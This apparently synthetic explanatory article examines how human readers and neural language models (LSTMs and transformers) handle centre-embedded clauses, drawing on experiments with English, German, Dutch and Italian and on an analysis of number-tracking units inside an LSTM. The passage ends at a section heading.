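# Nested Dependencies in Transformers and in Human Readers

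## Nested dependencies and how readers and language models are tested on them

A nested dependency is a pair of related words, such as a subject and its verb, that lies between the two words of another such pair. In "The keys that the man holds are red", the pair "man" and "holds" lies between "keys" and "are". Most English speakers read that sentence easily. If another clause is nested inside the one about the man, many of them can no longer follow the sentence, and with one more, almost nobody can. Linguists have argued since the 1950s about whether this limit is a property of languages or only of the people who use them. Researchers now use the same sentences to test transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, which learn grammar from text without explicit rules. Whether transformers handle nesting as people do depends a good deal on which sentences and test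 a researcher chooses.

### Levels and orders

"The cat meowed" has one subject and one verb. A clause in the middle gives "The cat that the dog chased meowed". This is centre-embedding: the main clause breaks off after "cat" and resumes at "meowed". The main clause's pair, "cat" and "meowed", is the outer dependency, and "dog" and "chased" form the inner one. The level of a sentence is the number of clauses centre-embedded one inside another, so this one is level 1. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, build their test sentences by adding one relative clause at a time, up to level 6. On that pattern:

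- Level 2 (two embedded clauses): The cat that the dog that the girl owned chased meowed.
- Level 3 (three embedded clauses): The cat that the dog that the girl that the teacher knew owned chased meowed.

A reader of the level-3 sentence reads four nouns before the first verb. Every noun except the innermost is the subject of one verb and the object of another. For example, "cat" is the subject of "meowed" and the object of "chased". Some authors count subject-verb pairs instead of embedded clauses. Bader (2018), in *The Limited Role of Number of Nested Syntactic Dependencies*, describes a level-2 sentence as having three nested dependencies because he includes the one in the main clause.

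Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, defines a phrase as nested when it falls totally within another phrase that has material both to its left and to its right. In his example, "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", the phrase from "the man" to "about" is nested between "called" and "up". Moving "up" next to "called" removes this nesting but keeps every word, so length and depth alone do not make a sentence nested. The sentence becomes right-branching, with each new clause attached to the end of the one before, and the reader never has to go back and finish an earlier one.

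Two subject-verb pairs can follow one another, nest or cross. With capitals for subjects and small letters for their verbs:

| Order | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | A a B b | The boy says that the girls sing |
| Nested | A B b a | The boy that the girls like sings |
| Crossed | A B a b | Dutch: "dat Jan de kinderen zag zwemmen" (word for word, "that Jan the children saw swim") |

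German puts the verbs in the opposite order from Dutch, so the pairs nest. In a 1986 experiment that Bader recounts, Dutch and German speakers rated such sentences in their own languages. With two pairs, the order made no significant difference. With three or four, the crossed Dutch sentences lost less acceptability than the nested German ones, though the average advantage was only about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

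In a nested sentence, a reader must use the stored nouns in reverse order. At level 2, the nouns arrive in the order "cat", "dog", "girl". The first verb, "owned", belongs to "girl", the last noun to arrive. The next verb, "chased", belongs to "dog", and "meowed" belongs to "cat". Computer scientists call a last-in, first-out store a stack. Crossed pairs need a queue, which is first-in, first-out.

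Producing nested sequences correctly does not show that a person uses a stack, because other procedures can give the same output. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, taught adults to produce sequences of paired items in nested or crossed order. A person with only a queue can produce the nested order by running through the list from the start to reach the last item, then again to reach the one before it, and so on. Each search is shorter than the previous one, so the pauses between responses should shrink. The errors, response times and a statistical model all favoured a queue for both orders. The sequences were artificial and lacked the grammar of a sentence, and Ferrigno and colleagues explicitly leave natural language aside.

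### How deep real sentences go

Writers rarely use deep nesting, and speakers hardly ever do. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples of centre-embedding at level 2 or deeper from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. The deepest written examples reached level 3, and multiple centre-embedding was practically absent from speech.

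He found no examples of the pattern in "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", where one relative clause sits inside another and each modifies a noun that is the object of its verb. This matters more for testing than the maximum does, because most comprehension tests for language models use this pattern, as does the level-2 cat sentence above. Its absence from a collection of 119 examples doesn't prove that nobody writes such sentences, but it means that readers and models have had almost no practice with them before being tested.

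Right-branching also becomes rarer with depth. In a later study, *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, Karlsson found that each additional level of embedding at the end of a sentence is about seven times rarer than the level before it, down to levels 4 and 5. So the rarity of deep center-embedding partly reflects a general reluctance to stack clauses, and the rest is specific to embedding in the middle of a sentence.

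### Competence and performance

Karlsson concluded from these counts that unrestricted recursion is not a central design feature of language in use. Chomsky would object to the words "language in use", because he separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it, which also depends on memory and attention. In his account, grammaticality is a matter of competence, while acceptability is a matter of performance. In 1963 Chomsky and a co-author called the sentence about the rat and the malt "confusing and improbable" but "perfectly grammatical", as quoted in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025).

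Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, explain the distinction through mental arithmetic. Someone may know the rules of multiplication perfectly and still fail to multiply two long numbers in their head. With pencil and paper they succeed, without having learned anything new. Miller and Chomsky then imagine two machines. One stores the general rules but has little working space, and the other is built to do only the small problems that the first can manage. The two behave identically until they are given more memory. The first then improves at once, while the second needs a redesign. Since people do improve with memory aids, Miller and Chomsky held that only the first kind of machine could model a person.

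They also worked out that a device with a fixed memory can follow left- or right-branching structures of any length, but can follow self-embedding, a clause within a clause of the same type, only to a fixed depth, which increases with memory. This predicts that readers will have trouble with nesting in particular, but not at which level the trouble should begin. Psychologists have proposed several more detailed theories of where it begins. A drawback of distinguishing competence from performance is that no count of sentences in use can refute a claim about competence, because its defenders can attribute any gap to performance. Experiments that reduce the memory load are a fairer test.

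Miller and Chomsky proposed judging a model of human language users by whether its limitations correspond to human ones. By that criterion, a machine that never failed on nested sentences would be a poor model of a human reader.

### How language models read

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence. For "The cat meowed", with the upright bar read as "given":

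$$P(\text{the cat meowed}) = p(\text{the}) \times p(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) \times p(\text{meowed} \mid \text{the cat})$$

Training adjusts the model's internal weights so that it assigns higher probability to the words that actually come next in a large body of text. The text has no labels marking subjects or verbs, so any ability to match "keys" with "are" must develop because it improves the model's predictions.

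The models of 1963 predicted each word from a table of the preceding *k* words, so they could not handle long dependencies. Miller and Chomsky gave an ordinary sentence about people who called about renting a house, in which the plural subject is the second word and its verb is the seventeenth. To cover that gap, *k* must be at least 15. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, the table then needs 10<sup>45</sup> entries. Even with only four word categories at each step, a child would have to learn about 10<sup>9</sup> values in a childhood of 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. Neural networks compute each prediction with weights that all contexts share, so they do not need such a table.

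A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates its state, a single list of numbers of fixed size, at every word. That state must retain whatever the network will later need about "keys" while it reads "the man holds". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) compared Italian readers with a recurrent network that had two layers of 650 units and was trained on 80 million words from the Italian Wikipedia.

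A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position it has read. Its attention heads compare a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, and copy information in proportion to the match. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at the current position, the residual stream. At the point where "are" is due, a transformer can therefore draw directly on the vector for "keys", however many words have come between, so long as they fit in its input window. The difficulty shifts from keeping the noun to picking it. "Keys" and "man" are both available, and nothing in the attention mechanism itself imposes last-in, first-out order. The weights have to produce that order, or something that does the same work. (How far they can do so for nested brackets is partly a matter of mathematical proof.)

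### The tests

Agreement tests use a forced choice between verb forms. The experimenter gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The keys that the man holds", and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". The model scores a point if the correct form is more probable. Lakretz and colleagues also report a graded score, the probability of the correct form divided by the sum of the two, which distinguishes a narrow preference from a clear one. They tested people with violation detection, in which Italian speakers read sentences and reported agreement errors. The two tasks are similar, but the model has to predict the verb, whereas readers judge it after seeing it.

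Their two nested constructions are both level 1. Short-Nested sentences have the form "The keys that the man holds are red". Long-Nested sentences add a prepositional phrase between the inner subject and its verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The noun "cabinets" is an attractor, meaning that it is not the verb's subject but may cause the verb to agree with it in number. The outer subject, inner subject and attractor can each be singular or plural, which makes eight conditions. The Long-Nested example is in the PSP condition (plural, singular, plural).

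If a model had simply lost the information that "man" was singular, and had no preference for either verb form, it would choose the correct inner verb about 50 per cent of the time. Below-chance accuracy is a different kind of failure. A model that scores 20 per cent picks "hold" four times out of five, so its choice systematically follows either a noun other than the subject or a fixed preference for one verb form. In the PSP condition, the cause could be "keys", "cabinets" or a general preference for plural verbs. The other conditions can separate these causes. If accuracy recovers when "cabinets" becomes singular, the attractor caused the errors; if it recovers when "keys" does, the outer subject did. With a general plural preference, accuracy would stay low after either change.

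Comprehension questions are about who did what to whom. Hardt gives a model a sentence such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy" and asks "Who hit who?" The answer must name the driver and the student in the right roles. Chance accuracy is lower here and falls with depth. Picking two different nouns at random succeeds one time in six at level 2 and one in twenty at level 4. Madhusudan and colleagues ask six questions about every noun. These range from what the dog did to what chain of events led up to it, and some require causal reasoning as well as grammar.

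Acceptability ratings measure how natural a sentence sounds, which in Chomsky's terms is a fact about performance. Reading times record difficulty as it arises. In self-paced reading, the reader presses a key to bring up each new word or phrase, and a computer logs the delays. The usual counterpart to reading time in a language model is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word in its context. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers who compare surprisal with reading times assume that people slow down at words they did not expect. But reading does not always slow down as the number of open dependencies grows. Bader cites a Japanese experiment in which readers went faster when an extra object raised that number from three to four. The extra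 object belonged to the same verb as the other nouns in its clause, so it added no further level of nesting.

Results from these tests cannot be combined into a single score for "nesting". Long-Nested and level-2 sentences are easy to confuse because both contain three nouns, but all three nouns in a level-2 sentence are subjects that need their own verbs, while the attractor in a Long-Nested sentence needs none. The best-known agreement tests use level-1 sentences with an added phrase, while most comprehension tests use sentences at level 2 or higher. Agreement tests also check only whether the verb should be singular or plural, so a model could choose every verb form correctly and still mix up which of two singular nouns did the chasing.

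### What "the same way" can mean

A claim that transformers process nesting the same way as people may mean that the two are equally accurate, make similar errors or use the same procedure. Equal accuracy is the weakest of these claims, because a model and a group of readers can both get 70 per cent right and fail on entirely different sentences. Similarity in errors is a stronger claim, which would require, for instance, that both do worse on the inner verb than on the outer one and that the same attractors mislead both.

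Two systems can make the same errors without sharing an internal procedure. Miller and Chomsky's two calculating machines, for example, make identical errors but work differently. Similarly, a stack and a queue can yield the same nested sequence, and Ferrigno and colleagues needed response times to tell them apart. For a network, the corresponding evidence comes from altering its internal activity and seeing which predictions change. Two systems can also share a procedure but differ in accuracy, since a person scores higher with pencil and paper than without them while following the same rules.

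## Why people lose track of nested sentences

Miller and Chomsky's argument from fixed memory did not establish at what depth of nesting readers fail, or which unfinished dependency they lose track of. Later experiments have partly answered both questions. When a sentence nests three subject-verb pairs, readers usually have the most trouble with the middle pair, and whether they notice that its verb is missing depends on the language they are reading.

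### Recall, comprehension and training

In 1964 George Miller and Stephen Isard compared people's memory for nested sentences with their memory for right-branching versions. Performance dropped sharply once a sentence had more than one embedded clause. *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* (Larkin and Burns, 1977) notes that paraphrasing, acceptability judgments and reading efficiency all show a similar pattern.

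Training helps a little. In 1974 Blaubergs and Braine taught participants the structure of nested sentences before questioning them about examples. The participants then did worse on nested than on right-branching sentences only when there were three or more subject-object phrases. Three such phrases correspond to level 2 or level 3, depending on whether the main verb has its own object, so the training moved the limit by at most one level. Stolz had already found in 1967 that teaching people the construction did not radically improve their comprehension. Freedle and Craun reported in 1970 that extra rehearsal time and written aids could improve it somewhat. This is consistent with Miller and Chomsky's comparison to arithmetic, though the gain was smaller than the comparison implies.

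Larkin and Burns asked how much of the difficulty remains when there is no grammar to work out. Some of their 79 student participants heard lists of digits, letters followed by digits, or nouns followed by verbs. They had to pair the first item with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, as a nested sentence requires. Another group heard real sentences, such as "The wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered crumbled", and had to break each one into simple statements. The table gives the average number of correct pairs.

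| Material | 2 pairs (level 1) | 3 pairs (level 2) | 4 pairs (level 3) | 5 pairs (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.89 | 2.26 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Letters and digits | 1.80 | 2.07 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| Nouns and verbs | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Sentences | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Random pairing produces one correct pair on average at every length, because each of *n* items has a 1-in-*n* chance of being matched with its partner. So at level 2, people who heard real sentences did only slightly better than guessing. They made some errors even at level 1, and showed no sign of improving with practice over the 60 scored trials.

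Larkin and Burns concluded that an overloaded short-term memory is enough to explain the trouble with nested sentences, because sentences were not significantly harder than bare lists of the same nouns and verbs. The comparison is weaker than it looks because both groups were close to chance from level 3 onwards and could hardly have differed there. It therefore depends on level 2, with about 17 people in each group. List memory alone also does not explain why people did better on level-2 sentences when the meanings of the words limited which noun could go with which verb, since the same words in a list gave no such advantage.

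The students remembered the outermost pair and the two adjacent items in the centre of the list best, and the pairs in between worst.

### Nested German and crossed Dutch

If people stored open dependencies in a stack, nested order ought to suit them better than crossed order. Bach, Brown and Marslen-Wilson (1986), in *Crossed and Nested Dependencies in German and Dutch*, tested this with the verb clusters of the two languages, in the experiment that Bader recounts. Participants heard sentences with one to four verbs and rated them from 1 (easy) to 9 (difficult). They also rated right-branching paraphrases, which control for the fact that a sentence with more verbs has more content. German speakers disagree about whether the last verb should be an infinitive or a participle, so one German group heard each form. Subtracting the rating of the paraphrase from that of the cluster gives the difficulty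 due to the word order:

| Verbs in the cluster | Dutch (crossed) | German, infinitive (nested) | German, participle (nested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.03 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 2.37 | 2.04 |

The nested order is harder when a sentence has three or more verbs, but for speakers of both languages, going from two verbs to three adds far more difficulty than the choice of order does.

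Bach and his co-authors also asked what each person in the sentence had done. With three verbs, all three groups scored worst on the middle noun. The Dutch averaged 1.17 points for the first noun, 0.83 for the middle one and 1.50 for the last, while the German participle group averaged 1.02, 0.38 and 0.97. Both German groups made more errors about the last noun in a sentence with clustered verbs than in its paraphrase, but the Dutch did not. Bach and colleagues attribute this to when a listener can start assembling the sentence. In Dutch the main clause's verb comes first, and every later verb attaches to something already in place. In German the innermost verb comes first, and the listener has to keep its clause unattached until the last verb arrives.

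Nearly forty years later, Yadav, Frank and colleagues repeated the comparison online with new written materials in *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies* (2025). In their first experiment, 40 speakers of each language rated sentences from 0 to 100. Relative to the paraphrases, nested German was about 12 points harder than crossed Dutch when sentences had two verbs, but only about 4 points harder when they had three, the reverse of the 1986 pattern. The second experiment showed the words one at a time at a fixed pace, so people couldn't slow down for hard sentences. Among the 266 people analyzed, the German disadvantage was about 3 points with two verbs and 8 with three.

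Comprehension did not differ significantly between the two languages in either experiment. Yadav and colleagues measured it by asking people to pick the one true statement out of four, whereas the 1986 participants answered open questions, which are harder to get right by elimination. So there is good evidence that nested clusters feel harder than crossed ones, but rather less evidence that people understand them worse.

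The number of nested pairs alone does not determine the difficulty either. Bader had German speakers rate sentences with four nested dependencies spread over two clauses, each ending in a cluster of two verbs. The speakers found these as acceptable as control sentences with two dependencies, but found sentences with three dependencies in a single three-verb cluster only marginally acceptable. Part of what Bach and colleagues measured may therefore be the difficulty of combining three verbs into one cluster, which English relative clauses never require.

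### The missing-verb illusion

The most striking human result concerns an ungrammatical sentence:

*The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated.*

Many readers see nothing wrong with the sentence "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated", although "the maid" has no verb. The complete version has "was cleaning every week" after "sent over". The linguist Lyn Frazier discussed the two versions in 1985 and credited the observation to Janet Fodor. In 1999 Edward Gibson and James Thomas published the first experiment on the effect, a questionnaire in which people rated sentences without the middle verb no worse than complete ones.

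Morten Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald got a stronger result with a different procedure. Their participants read word by word, decided after each word whether the sentence was still grammatical, and rated the whole sentence at the end. They rated the ungrammatical version significantly higher. Christiansen and MacDonald had matched the two versions for length, so the preference was not simply for a shorter sentence. French speakers also prefer the version with the missing verb.

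Readers give ratings after they finish a sentence, so Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010) measured reading times in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*. Their sentences followed the pattern "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", with or without "hurt". A reader who notices the missing verb should slow down at "supervised" or just after it. Instead, the 49 English speakers in the first experiment took about a third longer to read the word after "supervised" when the sentence was complete, as estimated by the fitted model. The effect remained when other words separated the verbs, and it appeared again in an eye-tracking experiment, where readers spent more time rereading the complete sentences.

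The yes-or-no questions after the sentences were mainly meant to keep readers attentive, but the scores show that readers understood little. In the eye-tracking experiment, they answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly after complete sentences and 70 per cent after sentences with a missing verb, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

### The same sentences in German and Dutch

Leaving out the middle verb slows down German speakers reading German but speeds up English speakers. In a self-paced reading test by Vasishth and colleagues, 39 German speakers took roughly 15 per cent longer on both the main verb and the next word when the middle verb was missing. Eye tracking with another 51 readers also showed a slowdown at the main verb. German readers evidently still expect the middle verb when they reach the main verb.

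German requires a comma at each end of a relative clause, so German readers might keep track of the clauses by counting commas. To test this, Vasishth and colleagues added commas to the English sentences, but 50 more English speakers still read the ungrammatical version faster. Another English experiment with commas is harder to interpret because the direction reported in its text conflicts with the signs in its table. But English speakers have no practice using commas this way, so the experiments do not rule out that commas help Germans.

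Dutch makes a better test, since its relative clauses also end in the verb but need no commas. Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016), in *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, gave Dutch sentences of this kind to 24 native speakers, who slowed down when the middle verb was missing. The evidence is thinner than for German. The effect was clearest one word after the sentence became ungrammatical, and even there its 95 per cent interval just included zero. The sentences also differed in meaning from the English ones, so that in a typical item the mother frightened the daughter in Dutch but the daughter frightened the mother in English. Relative clauses of the Dutch kind, in which the noun being described is the subject of the clause, are generally easier. Frank and colleagues reply that a reader has to keep the same number of nouns and expected verbs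 in mind in both languages.

They then tested German and Dutch speakers in English. Both the 39 Germans and the 22 Dutch speakers in the analysis took longer over the complete sentences than over those missing a verb, as native English speakers do. If years of waiting for late verbs had trained these readers' memory, the training should have helped them in English too. The Dutch, who were students of English and scored higher on a proficiency test, showed the stronger illusion, so poor English is unlikely to explain it, although the comparison between the two groups was made after the fact.

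A fixed limit on human memory cannot by itself explain these results. Dutch readers presumably have the same memory capacity when reading either language, but the missing verb makes reading easier for them only in English.

### Storage and integration cost

Gibson's Dependency Locality Theory (2000), which succeeded a 1998 version, attributes the difficulty of a sentence to two costs. Storage cost is the number of words still needed to complete the sentence grammatically, though counting the verbs is enough here. Integration cost arises when a reader has to connect a new word to earlier ones. In the form Bader uses, a noun or verb that introduces a new person, thing or event adds one unit. Each connection to an earlier word adds another unit for every new person, thing or event in between.

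The level-2 cat sentence and a right-branching paraphrase have the same eleven words. The storage column shows how many verbs are still needed after each word.

| Nested | Integration | Storage | Right-branching | Integration | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | The | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | girl | 1 | 1 |
| that | 0 | 2 | owned | 1 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 2 | the | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | dog | 1 | 0 |
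| that | 0 | 3 | that | 0 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 3 | chased | 1 | 0 |
| girl | 1 | 3 | the | 0 | 0 |
| owned | 2 | 2 | cat | 1 | 0 |
| chased | 6 | 1 | that | 0 | 1 |
| meowed | 5 | 0 | meowed | 1 | 0 |

At "owned", the verb itself adds one unit of processing load. Its subject, "girl", adds nothing because it is right beside the verb, and its object, "dog", adds one more unit because "girl" lies in between. The load is much higher at "chased", where the verb adds one unit, the link to its subject "dog" adds two (for "girl" and "owned"), and the link to its object "cat" adds three (for "dog", "girl" and "owned"). "Meowed" adds one unit plus four for the distance back to "cat". In the right-branching sentence, every verb is next to its subject, and neither measure ever exceeds one.

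The calculation explains why nested sentences are harder than right-branching ones and why difficulty rises steeply with depth. The level-1 sentence "The cat that the dog chased meowed" peaks at three units, half the level-2 peak. The calculation also predicts that the middle verb is the hardest point in the level-2 sentence. Bader's further experiments with German gave evidence for both storage cost and integration cost. Where the two made opposite predictions, storage cost had the greater influence on ratings, but raising integration cost in sentences with two embeddings still made them less acceptable.

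The missing-verb illusion is harder to derive. As Vasishth and colleagues point out, a reader who meets only two verbs must treat the last one as the middle verb, and so faces the middle verb's processing difficulty. With the numbers above, the peak difficulty is still 6. The ungrammatical version is easier only if we sum the difficulty over all the verbs, which gives 8 instead of 13. By that measure, omitting any verb would make the sentence easier, and omitting the middle one reduces the total most.

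Total integration cost, however, does not explain the Dutch advantage. If a sentence has three nouns followed by three verbs, and only the distance from each verb to its own noun counts, the verbs' costs are 0, 2 and 4 units in the nested German order and 2 units each in the crossed Dutch order. Both orders add up to 6, so the total predicts no difference between the languages. The peak cost does predict a difference, because it is 4 in German and 2 in Dutch. Yadav and colleagues likewise explain their result by the longest dependency in the sentence. Peak cost can therefore explain the Dutch advantage and total cost can explain the English illusion, but no single way of combining the costs explains both.

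Gibson and Thomas explained the illusion more specifically. In their account, the reader of the apartment sentence is waiting for several things by the time "service" arrives, and each expectation takes up more memory with every new noun. The verb for "maid" and its object position take two units each, the verb for "service" and its object position take one each, and the main verb is assumed to take none. When the total of six exceeds what memory can hold, the reader drops the expectation that takes the most memory, the one for the middle verb. The complete sentence then has one more verb than the reader expects, and reading slows at or just after the last verb.

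English reading times fit this closely. German and Dutch reading times contradict it, because the nouns arrive in the same order in those languages and the processing difficulty is the same. Distance also does not always slow readers down. In experiments in German, Hindi and English, people read a verb faster when more words came before it, apparently because they had more reason to expect it.

### Retrieval by cues

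Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth proposed in 2005 that readers resolve dependencies by searching memory rather than by keeping a running list of open ones. Each word is stored with a set of features, and a verb later triggers a search for an item that fits it, such as a singular noun that can be its subject. More than one item may fit, and items that share features compete to be retrieved.

The model, which is a computer program, assigns every item in memory an activation:

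$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j\,(S - \ln \text{fan}_j)$$

*B* is the item's own activation, which decays with time since its last use. The sum runs over the cues that the item matches. *W* is the weight of a cue, *S* is a constant, and the fan of a cue is the number of items in memory that match it. Retrieval time is proportional to $e^{-A_i}$, so items with low activation take longer to retrieve, and readers more often retrieve a competing item instead.

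When a reader reaches "chased" in the cat sentence, "cat", "dog" and "girl" are all singular nouns for animals or people that could chase something. A cue that would have matched one noun therefore matches three. If that cue carries half the total weight, retrieval takes $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as long. None of these features identifies "dog" as the subject of "chased".

Larkin and Burns's listeners did better on level-2 sentences when meaning restricted which nouns could go with which verbs. Competition between similar nouns explains this result, but distance does not. A tapestry cannot view a curator, so "viewed" is a better cue to its subject in that sentence than "chased" is in the one about the cat. Competition may also partly explain why results were worst for the middle noun in both languages in 1986, since it has neither the first noun's advantage of coming first nor the last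 noun's advantage of being recent. If nouns compete in this way, one that matches a verb only in number could mislead a reader about agreement, the kind of error Lakretz and colleagues looked for in Italian.

A verb that never appears cannot trigger a memory search, so explaining the missing-verb illusion requires the extra assumption that expectations for verbs are also held in memory, where they can decay or be confused with one another. But expectations that decay in English should also decay in Dutch. The Dutch sentences even had an adverb after each relative pronoun, which put more time and words between the nouns and their verbs. According to the model, this should have made forgetting more likely, yet the Dutch readers still slowed down when the verb was missing.

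### Experience with the construction

Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 1999 that the limit on nesting comes from how people learn a language from examples, with no separate memory store that fills up. They trained small networks of an early type, called simple recurrent networks, to predict the next word in miniature artificial languages, some with nested dependencies and others with crossed or right-branching ones. The networks became less accurate with depth, as people do, though they had no built-in maximum depth. They handled crossed dependencies better than nested ones, in line with the results of Bach and colleagues. Their predictions also favoured a level-2 sentence without its middle verb over the complete one. In 2009 Christiansen and MacDonald applied networks of this kind to the English ratings they had collected.

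Of the three accounts, only the experience account predicts a difference between languages. Three verbs in a row are rare in English and much more common in German and Dutch. English readers have seldom seen a third verb follow two others, so they find it surprising even when the grammar requires it. On this view, Dutch speakers who read a lot of English pick up the English pattern and the illusion that comes with it. The students of English in Frank and colleagues' experiment did show the stronger effect.

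Two sets of simulations bear this out. Felix Engelmann and Vasishth trained simple recurrent networks on artificial languages in 2009 and found the illusion more pronounced when verbs came early in the clause than when they came last. Frank and colleagues used a single network that had learned from more than 10 million real Dutch and English sentences. They measured its surprisal on the word after the last verb in their own test sentences:

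| Language | Complete sentence | Middle verb missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 3.49 | 4.40 |
| English | 2.46 | 2.15 |

One network, with one set of weights, thus reproduced the reversal between the languages, but it did not match people in every detail. Frank and colleagues think the slowdown in English begins at the last verb and does not show up until the next word because button presses lag behind reading. In the network, however, the difference at the last verb was not statistically reliable.

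Explaining difficulty by rarity can also be circular, since speakers may avoid deep nesting because it is hard. Simulations with a simple recurrent network cannot separate the effects of experience from those of limited memory, because the network's fixed-size state loses information over distance whatever the training text contains. They show that changing the language is enough to reverse the illusion in a system with limited memory, but not that memory plays no part.

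Some of the human evidence suggests a limit that does not come from exposure to a language. Larkin and Burns had people pair digits in lists, which have no grammar or usage statistics, and pairing became less efficient with length at a rate comparable to that for sentences. Frank and colleagues also found that the English illusion did not fade as participants read more of the complete level-2 sentences. However, they may have used too few sentences to detect adaptation, though readers can adapt quickly to other unusual constructions, in one experiment after 18 examples.

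*Processing multiple non-adjacent dependencies* (de Vries, Geukes and colleagues, 2012) tested this more directly by teaching German and Dutch speakers artificial sequences with two or three dependencies in nested or crossed order. With three nested dependencies, the learners had trouble with the middle one, much as English and French readers do with the missing verb, but they had no such trouble when the dependencies were crossed. Whether they spoke German or Dutch made little difference.

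The same populations that notice a missing verb in their own language lose track of the middle dependency when the material is new to them, and Frank and colleagues' participants also missed it in English. One interpretation, close to the one Vasishth and colleagues prefer, is that everyone has trouble with the middle of a nested structure, but long practice with clause-final verbs strengthens readers' expectation of such a verb. On this interpretation, Frank and colleagues' English results indicate that the benefit is limited to the language in which the reader acquired it.

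## Number units in a recurrent network, and the test of their prediction on Italian readers

Researchers built each of these explanations to fit results from people, but Yair Lakretz and his co-workers started from a language model. They found a mechanism for number agreement inside it, worked out which nested sentences the mechanism could not handle, and then tested those sentences on Italian readers. Their prediction was partly correct, and this is the only case in the field in which researchers used a mechanism found in a network to predict human errors before anyone had measured them.

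The work dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network that was standard for language models until transformers replaced it. Arehalli and Linzen, in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (2024), recount how linguists became interested in these networks. In 2016 Tal Linzen and co-workers concluded that an LSTM could not learn agreement just by learning to predict words. Two years later Kristina Gulordava and co-workers showed that a better-trained LSTM did learn it, even in nonsense sentences, where meaning gave no help. Most of these studies tested only whether the network got the verb right. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), searched Gulordava's English network for the parts responsible for agreement.

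### Two units out of 1,300

The network has two layers of 650 units. Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and retested the network on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy". Only two units had a large effect by themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, where "small" means a drop of less than 10 per cent.

| Subject, noun in between | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
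|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | small | small |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 54.2 | small |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | small | 48.0 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | small | 78.3 |

Without unit 988, the network does little better than chance when a plural noun follows a singular subject, and unit 776 is just as important for plural subjects. Lakretz and colleagues call the two units long-range number units. The network needs neither unit for short sentences such as "The boy probably greets the guy".

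Each LSTM unit has a memory cell that holds one number. Three gates, with values between 0 and 1, control what happens to that number at every word:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

$C_{t-1}$ is the cell's content after the previous word, and $\tilde{C}_t$ is a new candidate value. The input gate, *i*, sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The forget gate, *f*, has a misleading name, because a value of 1 keeps all the old content and 0 erases it. The output gate, *o*, sets how much of the content reaches the rest of the network as *h*.

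An ideal unit would carry the number of "boy" across "near the cars" as follows. At "boy", *f* is 0 and *i* is 1, so the cell drops its old content and stores the value for a singular subject. For the next three words, *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, so the cell keeps that value ($C_t = C_{t-1}$). "Cars" does not affect the cell because the equation multiplies its candidate value by zero. Just before the verb, *o* rises to 1 and the stored value raises the probability of "greets" relative to "greet".

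Units 988 and 776 come close to this, each for its own grammatical number, but their input gates close only partly at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

The network also encodes number in a less robust way. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the activity of all the other units. It worked for a few words but gave the opposite answer once the second noun arrived, because the activity now matched the latest noun. They identified ten of these short-range units. Removing all ten hurt performance on easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. The long-range units almost always held the right number even when the network got the verb wrong, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units interfered in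 those cases.

The gates also need a signal for where a dependency begins and ends. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicts how many phrases are still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", for example, 6 phrases are open at "teachers" and 2 at "are". One of these syntax units, unit 1150, stays active from the main subject to the main verb and drops sharply afterwards, even if another verb comes in between. It has exceptionally strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates, so while it is active, both units keep the grammatical number they have stored and block new input.

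The evidence for this part is less direct. Removing all the syntax units together lowered accuracy on most sentence types with a noun between the subject and verb, but the special role of unit 1150 is inferred from its activity and connection weights.

### Twenty Italian networks

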